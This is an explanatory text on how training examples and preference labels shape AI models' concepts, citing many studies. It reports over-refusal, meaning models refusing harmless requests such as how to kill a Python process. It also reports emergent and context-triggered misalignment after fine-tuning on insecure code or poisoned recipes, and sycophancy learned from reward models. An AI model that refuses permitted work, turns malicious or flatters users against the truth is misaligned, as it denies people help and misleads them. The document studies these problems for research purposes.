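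Suppose training brings each weight to 2 and the starting score to −3. A bomb request scores 3, and the program refuses it with probability 0.95. A birthday poem scores −3, which gives a probability of 0.05. The question about cleaning a rifle has two of the features, so it scores 1 and the program refuses it with probability 0.73. The request for help talking a diabetic out of taking insulin has only the injury feature, so it scores −1 and the probability of refusal is 0.27.

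Training on more bomb requests and poems would make this worse. If further training doubled all four numbers, the program would do better on the training examples, but it would refuse the rifle question with probability 0.88 and the insulin request with probability 0.12.

A language model doesn't start with equal weights, and it may already represent likely injury more strongly than the word "rifle". But its training examples also contain many features that occur together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during this kind of training and found that the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages. The paper explains that a training step on one prompt also changes how the model responds to other prompts it processes in a similar way. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided the training answers into a statement of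 refusal and a reason, and found that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this problem, which researchers call over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. A model therefore can't pass both sets by refusing everything or by answering everything.

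Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions set in a safe context such as a video game, fully refusing 24 out of 25. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, and a Mistral model refused under 1%. But the Mistral model fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe questions, compared with 99.5% for Llama 2 and 97.5% for GPT-4.

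Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models relied too heavily on particular words, a problem they call "lexical overfitting". They suspected that "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. Llama 2's standing instructions, which emphasised safety, also caused some of the refusals. Removing them cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without any change to the model's weights.

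The partial refusals show that a model can interpret a question correctly and still react to its wording. When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 first said it could not suggest harmful activities, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. The list shows that it could interpret "killing time" figuratively.

### What models refuse once the harm is gone

Xue and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by removing the harmful part of each training request. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a request, then rewrite the request to keep only those events. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then gave the rewritten request to GPT-4o, and tried again if it didn't answer.

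Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 (one that rarely refuses) refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the rewritten ones. When generic harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. Llama 2 was trained with a variant of the method. It refused 22% before training, 95% after training on harmful requests alone, and 67% after training on the mixture.

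The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewritten requests in three steps, each producing a version less like the original. The filing cabinet request became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. With the mixture, Llama 3's refusals fell from 71% to 45% by the last step, so refusal depended partly on how closely a harmless request resembled a harmful one from training. Similarly, in the models' internal states, the ordinary user requests that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to the rewritten requests than the ones it answered.

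As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose using the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless half of the training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | Generic harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
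|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary user requests refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Difficult borderline but harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
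| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics problems, but the model still refused more than half of the requests in the two hardest sets of harmless requests, far more than before safety training. It also refused fewer harmful requests than the model trained on generic examples. This difference was larger when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them. On SORRY-Bench, the model then failed to refuse 25.3% of harmful requests with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with generic ones.

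The 95.75% figure isn't typical of safety training. In the same experiment, a Qwen model trained with the generic examples refused 30.4% of the mathematics problems, and Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning refused none. The model that refused 95.75% may have tied refusal to something as general as being asked a question, since it's otherwise unclear why it would treat a school mathematics problem like a request for help with a crime. All these models are small and old. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which doesn't distinguish useful answers from useless ones.

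### Near misses

The rewritten requests work much like what the computer scientist Patrick Winston called near misses. His 1970 doctoral thesis described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures made of toy blocks. An arch had two upright blocks supporting a third. If the program then saw the same structure with the uprights touching, labelled "not an arch", it could conclude that an arch needs a gap between them. A random pile of blocks would have taught it much less, because a pile differs from an arch in so many ways.

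The question about cleaning a rifle is a near miss for "harmful". Suppose we add it to the earlier program's training examples with a helpful answer. It shares two features with the bomb requests but has the opposite label, so the weights for weapons and instructions no longer help separate the two groups. The weights that separate them most clearly are now 6 for likely injury and 0 for the other two features, and the starting score is still −3. Long training of a program like this one tends towards such weights. Adding this one example, which has nothing to do with insulin, corrects both of the program's mistakes. The probability of refusing the rifle question falls from 0.73 to 0.05, and the probability of refusing the insulin request rises from 0.27 to 0.95.

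A generic harmless example, such as a birthday poem, differs from a bomb request in topic, tone and purpose. A model can tell the two apart by any of these differences, so after training on 22,000 such examples, it may still refuse based on the same incidental features. This is also why adding more bomb requests and poems eliminated none of the 64 rules in the earlier count.

Xue and colleagues' paraphrases are a better test of this than the comparison with Alpaca, in which the two sets of examples also differed in size and source. When they trained Llama 3 on looser paraphrases of the matched examples, its refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55%, and then to 60% with the loosest version. So the closeness of the match seems to matter, although the looser paraphrases also reduced the share of harmful requests the model let through, from 8.0% to about 4%.

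A developer who finds that a model refuses too much should therefore probably look for harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones before collecting thousands more at random. In this experiment, GPT-4o supplied those requests, deciding what to remove from each harmful request and whether the result was acceptable. The matched examples therefore reflected GPT-4o's concept of harm, which may not be the developer's. They also covered only the incidental features of one set of harmful requests, which may explain why so many refusals remained on other tests.

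### Over-refusal in current models

Llama 2's refusal rates are a poor guide to those of today's assistants. Even among older open models, over-refusal varies widely. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 of them on borderline prompts and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. A model's rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 0.16% of harmful ones, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests.

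Some refusals depended on words for groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and a closely related model refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Perhaps such words appear mostly beside hateful content in safety training data, just as "killing" may have appeared mostly in requests about violence.

The strongest recent models rarely over-refuse on standard tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, said the model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics. However, in one set of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably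 than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Outside testers have found far higher refusal rates in biology and cybersecurity. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which used biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign category, though that category had only twelve prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of the full set, which also included riskier prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

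These refusals may come from separate classifiers, which Anthropic runs to detect and block dangerous content, rather than from what the model has learned about harm. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, recorded refusals on 80% of items with Claude Fable 5 and 41% with Fable 5.1. Nearly all the refusals came with a notice about restricted cybersecurity content. The drop between versions is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1. The company also said it had deliberately set a wide safety margin, so the classifiers would still block some harmless uses.

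A model can refuse harmless requests because it has mislearned a concept or because its developer has set a wide safety margin. With a wide margin, a classifier could rank requests by risk in the order its developer wants and still block harmless ones, because the developer has chosen to stop anything above a low level of risk. A mislearned concept puts requests in the wrong order. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing similar requests can help.

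One such comparison suggests that wording still matters. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to make decisions about risk for different beneficiaries. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 70% of the scenarios written about AI systems but 33% of those written about people. It refused every decision that concerned itself, even when the tokens at stake stood for no outside reward. Neither the expected payoff nor the size of the risk explained the pattern. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused nothing in the same tests. The refusals came from a safety filter and included no reasons, so what triggered them remains unknown.

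### When training on bad code changes everything else

In over-refusal, a model extends a learned response to requests that look like its training examples. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to requests that look nothing like them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. After this training, the model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice, and expressions of willingness to harm people. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

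The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers had selected those questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still high for a model fine-tuned only on code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in the original study. In the first, the model learned from the same coding requests paired with secure code. It did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The second control kept exactly the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students in a security course what to avoid. The model did not become broadly misaligned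 in this control either.

The second control also didn't prevent the model from learning the narrow task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching examples wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples.

So the difference must come from the request the code answers. Several rules fit the original examples, including "write insecure code", "be careless", "deceive the user" and "be malicious". The last two don't fit the teaching examples nearly as well, because a teacher who asks for flawed code and gets it has not been deceived or harmed. The teaching examples therefore work a little like near misses, because they keep the code the same but change the request so that the code is no longer a betrayal.

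This explanation fits the view of Marks, Lindsey and Olah that training mostly selects among characters the model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They found that the misalignment varies considerably between questions, and that a model's internal states before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The result therefore depends on associations the model already had as well as on the fine-tuning examples.

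The control is less clear-cut than it first appeared, because a stated teaching purpose seems to reduce misalignment in some models without reliably preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. With the same wording, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples reached only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found no clear difference in its runs between models trained on the insecure code and models trained on the teaching version.

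### How common is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code. They tested them with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

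The researchers counted a model as misaligned only if its answers were significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. They ran each experiment twice with different random starting conditions. Three of the twelve models were misaligned once, and only two were misaligned both times. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but that correlation depends mostly on a few very large models.

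The broad misalignment usually appeared late in training. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before the misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore attribute the misalignment to training for too long and think developers can avoid it.

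Their results with medical advice are less encouraging. All twelve models became misaligned on the same test after training on reckless answers to patients, and stopping training early could not prevent this without leaving much of the task unlearned. But some of the measured misalignment may just have been the behaviour the researchers had trained, since reckless medical advice endangers people and the test included questions about human safety. Seven of the twelve models also became less truthful on a separate test of common misconceptions, which is a better sign of overly broad learning.

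### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

One possible remedy is to add good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when asked to write its answers inside a piece of Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

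This resembles what happened with the generic harmless examples in the refusal experiments. The helpful conversations looked quite different from the coding tasks, so a model could fit both sets by behaving badly when a prompt looked like code and well otherwise. The helpful conversations restricted the bad behaviour to certain contexts but didn't remove it.

The researchers showed this more clearly by training GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When asked what to do about being bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with none for the same question about a road trip. The model had correctly learned that fish marked the bad examples, but its misbehaviour when fish came up went well beyond poisoning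 recipes.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When it had to answer inside Python code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is low but about ten times the rate without that requirement. Stopping training early may leave a similar problem in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that with prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, whereas an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than one trained on secure code.

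A developer who tests only ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had written the recipes. A company that combines data from many teams and suppliers may not know which incidental features distinguish its bad examples, or which contexts to test as a result.

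## What do preference labels teach about words such as helpful?

Incidental features can also mislead a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. The two answers in a pair usually differ in several ways, such as length, tone, accuracy and layout, but the label doesn't show which difference decided the choice, or what the person took "better" or "helpful" to mean.

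### From choices to scores

Suppose a user writes, "I've failed my driving test three times. What should I do?" Answer A lists the most common faults and explains how to practise avoiding them. Answer B tells the user that many good drivers fail several times and suggests a week's rest before booking again. A reward model gives the answers scores, r(A) and r(B). Most reward models turn these scores into a prediction with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

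P(a labeller chooses A) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Each comparison in the training data adds a loss of

−ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is 0.05 if the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower, so training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the driving question would leave the loss unchanged, so no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes helpful.

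Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)

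The number β sets how strongly the training favours high scores.

### One score for two meanings

Now suppose that 60% of labellers take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, while 40% take it to mean supportive and choose B. If the reward model gives A a lead of g, its average loss on this pair is

−0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln σ(−g)

This is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, so the best lead is g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

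A different group of labellers might all mean the same thing by "helpful". They might weigh advice against comfort in the same way and find A slightly better, so that each would choose A about 60% of the time. The lead that best fits their labels is again 0.41. Both groups produce the same pooled labels, so a reward model trained on those labels can't learn which group they came from. More labels for the pair would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

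The difference matters to a developer. If the labellers use "helpful" in two ways, the assistant could ask the user which kind of help they want. If they share one meaning and find the choice close, either answer will do. Comparing other pairs of answers can rule out some explanations but not all. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of labellers could produce the same percentages if nobody records who chose what.

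Training can also turn a narrow majority into near unanimity. Suppose the assistant originally gives only answers A and B, each half the time. If A has a lead of 0.41, the trained assistant will give A 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. With β at 10, users would hardly ever get B, the supportive answer, although 40% of labellers thought it was more helpful.

Instructions can narrow what labellers take "helpful" to mean. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what the word meant, but the instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* defined it as following the user's intention and helping to solve the task. Being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful, but labellers could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were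 low. Careful labellers could still disagree about what counted as "much" or "slightly".

Frequent contact between researchers and labellers may help too. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of safety judgements, reports that its researchers and labellers disagreed about what made an answer harmless. They differed over how much harmlessness depended on correctness and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers blamed their own overly simple criteria, and for a time they discussed the labellers' questions almost daily.

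### Do labellers have a preference to report?

The 60/40 example assumes that every labeller has a view about which answer is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labellers often have no such view. The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or gave different answers when the wording changed.

They distinguish four kinds of response. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone with no real preference. A "constructed preference" is formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A "measurement artifact" comes from a failure of the task, as when a labeller misreads it. A "genuine preference" reflects what the labeller values, though they may not have fully settled on it.

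The researchers propose telling these apart by checking whether people give consistent answers. A developer can show a labeller the same item again, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about related items. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including an exchange of greetings that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four were artifacts, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

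The researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures don't mean that only one preference label in 44 is genuine. They also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by asking whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that they classed every inconsistency over routine content as a non-attitude.

The rewording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. In three pairs, the two prompts meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

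The more consistent half of labellers also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So the choice of labellers can change what a model learns to classify as harmful. But the reversals don't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could partly explain why consistent labellers gave higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the highly inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model.

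They accept that preference data can be sound if labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views, and are given a task that captures those views without distorting them. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. Even a constructed preference can be useful. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A.

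But none of the consistency checks would detect the problem in the 60/40 example, because a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean supportive will pass them all. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about labellers who read "helpful" as informative, supportive or actionable. They suggest interviewing labellers or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same item differently.

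### Length and style

Even when labellers agree and choose carefully, a reward model may learn something other than what they were judging. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so the model can predict many choices from length. Pairs with a long wrong answer and a short right one would distinguish "longer" from "better", but such pairs may be rare in the training data.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses three tests, including a hard set from RM-Bench in which the better answer has the less appealing style. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than guessing on this set. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies whether paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks affect the scores reward models give.

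Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this with mathematics questions, because an answer can be made much longer and remain correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored wordy answers higher, while some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and scored them lower. A reward model that marks down a correct answer for its length hasn't learned the intended concept either.

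Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Suppose long answers tend to have more bold text, and a developer subtracts points for length. Bold text still predicts which answer people chose, so the assistant can raise its score by using more of it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), named after this kind of shift, argues that it happens because reward models rely on several related features, each of which carries some information about quality. The paper lists other biases in recent reward models, including favouring overconfidence, redundant white space and invented supporting details. Yet, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out, earlier remedies generally dealt with a single bias that researchers had to identify first.

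Developers can skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of answers, but the shortcuts remain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined such pairs and found that length was an easy shortcut in those from Qwen and Gemma models. The answers in a set from Olmo 2 models differed little in length, but a simple classifier could still separate them by style. The study didn't remove these style differences and retrain, so it doesn't prove that they caused the poor results it observed.

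### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a more serious shortcut because it can make an assistant less truthful. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models tended to repeat users' views. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. This suggested that a reward model could learn from the labels to score agreement highly.

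Shapira and colleagues consider requests in which the user holds a false belief, and compare answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. They worked out that light training increases sycophancy if the endorsing answers have the higher average score. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labellers' choices, the endorsing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of labellers choosing them over the correcting answers are positive.

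Labellers can choose the endorsing answer most of the time even when this condition fails. Suppose they compare ten pairs of answers. In nine, 60% choose the endorsing answer, which gives log-odds of 0.41 each. In the tenth, the endorsing answer is dangerous and only 1% choose it, which gives −4.60. Overall, labellers choose the endorsing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Stronger training can reverse this, because it depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average. A few endorsing answers with very high scores could therefore make the assistant more sycophantic.

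The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded challenge to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

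Reward models scored correction above agreement on most of these prompts, so they don't simply equate "helpful" with "agrees with me". But they score agreement higher often enough for training to make some answers worse. Shapira and colleagues also note that in 2025 OpenAI attributed a decline in a deployed model's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who writes a request also judges the answers, because that person may believe a mistake the request contains. Bai and colleagues collected their data this way, but nobody has tested the conjecture. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, a developer would need to know which users were mistaken and to detect agreement reliably, even when it is only implied.

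### What labellers reward in different datasets

Researchers usually have to suspect a bias before they can test for it, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find biases without naming them first. They turned the difference between the two answers in each pair into a list of numbers, then trained a small network to represent each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

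The table gives some of their results. HH-RLHF is the data Bai and colleagues collected, LMArena is a website where users compare models, and Community Alignment is a dataset of conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
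| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3 |

Developers often combine preference datasets, although the datasets can reward opposite behaviour. HH-RLHF labellers tended to prefer answers that refused violent and illegal requests, while LMArena users tended to choose answers that complied. A reward model trained on both would learn a compromise between the two groups' uses of "better", and neither group intended that compromise.

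The sustainability result shows how easily a reward model could learn the wrong rule. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the labellers were rejecting irrelevant remarks, because the users hadn't asked about sustainability. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. "Avoid irrelevant remarks" and "avoid sustainability" both fit these choices, but they lead to different answers when a user asks how to reduce the environmental impact of a holiday.

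A dataset also can't teach a preference about something that never varies between the two answers. PRISM's pairs came from 21 models and often differed in tone or in whether the model would discuss a topic. Community Alignment's pairs differed more in content, and came from one model that the researchers had asked for answers reflecting diverse values. The labellers in both projects had the same instructions, but their choices could teach different things.

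The features only partly explain the choices. They captured about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting them, and a feature that predicts a choice need not have caused it. But they were accurate enough to help correct the data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Guessing would score 25%. To make this correction, however, the researchers had to decide that the users' choices were wrong, so they replaced the users' standard with their own.

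### Helpful and harmless in one reward model

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined this conflict by training small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both. The table shows how often the reward models scored the right answer higher on XSTest, the set of safe questions and similar unsafe ones.

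| Right answer | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a safe question | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Refuse an unsafe question | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |

Neither specialised model had learned much about which questions were harmful. One nearly always preferred a response and the other a refusal. Models trained on the combined data learned to tell harmful questions from harmless ones to some extent, because a model with a fixed preference for responding or refusing can't score well on both rows.

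On one set of pairs in which the worse answer looked helpful but wasn't, the harmlessness-trained models chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness-trained models and 21% for those trained on both. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign of robustness to misleading answers. But the harmlessness-trained models were right only 18% of the time on an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, and a model that simply preferred the less helpful-looking answer would produce both results.

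The researchers then looked for the units in each network that were most active on helpfulness or harmlessness data. About half of the units in the two sets belonged to both, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared units in the combined model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the units specific to one quality lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. There were roughly twice as many shared units as units specific to either quality, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

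Copying activity from the two specialised models into the shared units tended to push the combined model's harmlessness results in opposite directions. Helpfulness results showed almost no such pattern. The two qualities therefore seem to compete for some of the same units, though the evidence is stronger for harmlessness. The conflict may be milder in large models, because Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models judged both qualities better and depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

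### Separate criteria and rubrics

One response is to label qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This at least shows which quality a labeller was judging, and lets a developer decide how much weight to give each. Researchers have also trained reward models to score quality and length separately, so they can discard the length score. This reduces a known length bias, but it doesn't settle whether a high score for "helpful" means that a response is informative or supportive.

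Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the request. On HH-RLHF, this raised the models' scores for predicting labellers' choices from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But length and refusal are also common shortcuts, so the improvement doesn't mean that the models had a better concept of helpfulness.

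A reward model can also learn its own way of dividing up conversations. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes one with 20 parts that specialised in different kinds of conversation, such as requests for advice about a personal or professional problem, while the model's accuracy stayed strong. These divisions could show that "helpful" works differently in different settings, although they sort conversations mainly by topic rather than by what labellers meant.

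Rubrics divide the judgement further by listing what a good answer should include or avoid. They make the criteria visible but don't remove length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. Criteria for avoiding something showed no such relationship with length. Researchers can also infer criteria from labellers' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of preferences into written principles, which can expose labellers' biases. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the written principles had missed.

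### Keeping track of disagreement

Another response is to preserve the disagreement between labellers. Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and weight them so that the weighted share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the driving question, a model that scores A higher could have a weight of 0.6 and a model that scores B higher a weight of 0.4. This matches the labels exactly, while a single model that always ranks the majority's answer first has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

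On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model of that kind, and the gains tapered off at about six. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split, but it still gives A the higher score, so strong training leads the assistant to give A nearly every time. With several reward models, a developer can train several assistants and let the user choose. But the method needs more than one label per pair, and many developers keep only the majority verdict. It also can't identify the labellers' real reasons, because many sets of reward models would match the same percentages.

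Recording who made each choice helps distinguish lasting differences between labellers from close calls. Suppose every labeller judges two requests like the one about the driving test. If 60% always take "helpful" to mean informative and 40% always take it to mean supportive, then 60% will choose the informative answer twice and 40% will never choose it. If instead everyone finds each choice close and independently has a 60% chance of choosing the informative answer each time, about 36% will choose it twice, 48% once and 16% never. The informative answer's overall share is 60% in both cases. Even the individual records don't show whether someone who always chooses support has a different meaning of "helpful" or values comfort more.

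Movva and colleagues used such records in the Community Alignment data. Labellers disagreed most about layout. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for layout improved predictions of their other choices by about 1.1% after 16 conversations. The gain was small, but the researchers deliberately chose a low-risk feature because adapting an assistant to each user's politics could create echo chambers.

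### Putting preferences into words

Developers can also ask labellers for their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a task in which people compare mushrooms and say which features matter to them. Someone who mentions only colour and shape probably doesn't care about weight. In the driving example, a labeller could say that A was better because it gave specific advice, and that single comparison would be enough to tell the two meanings of "helpful" apart.

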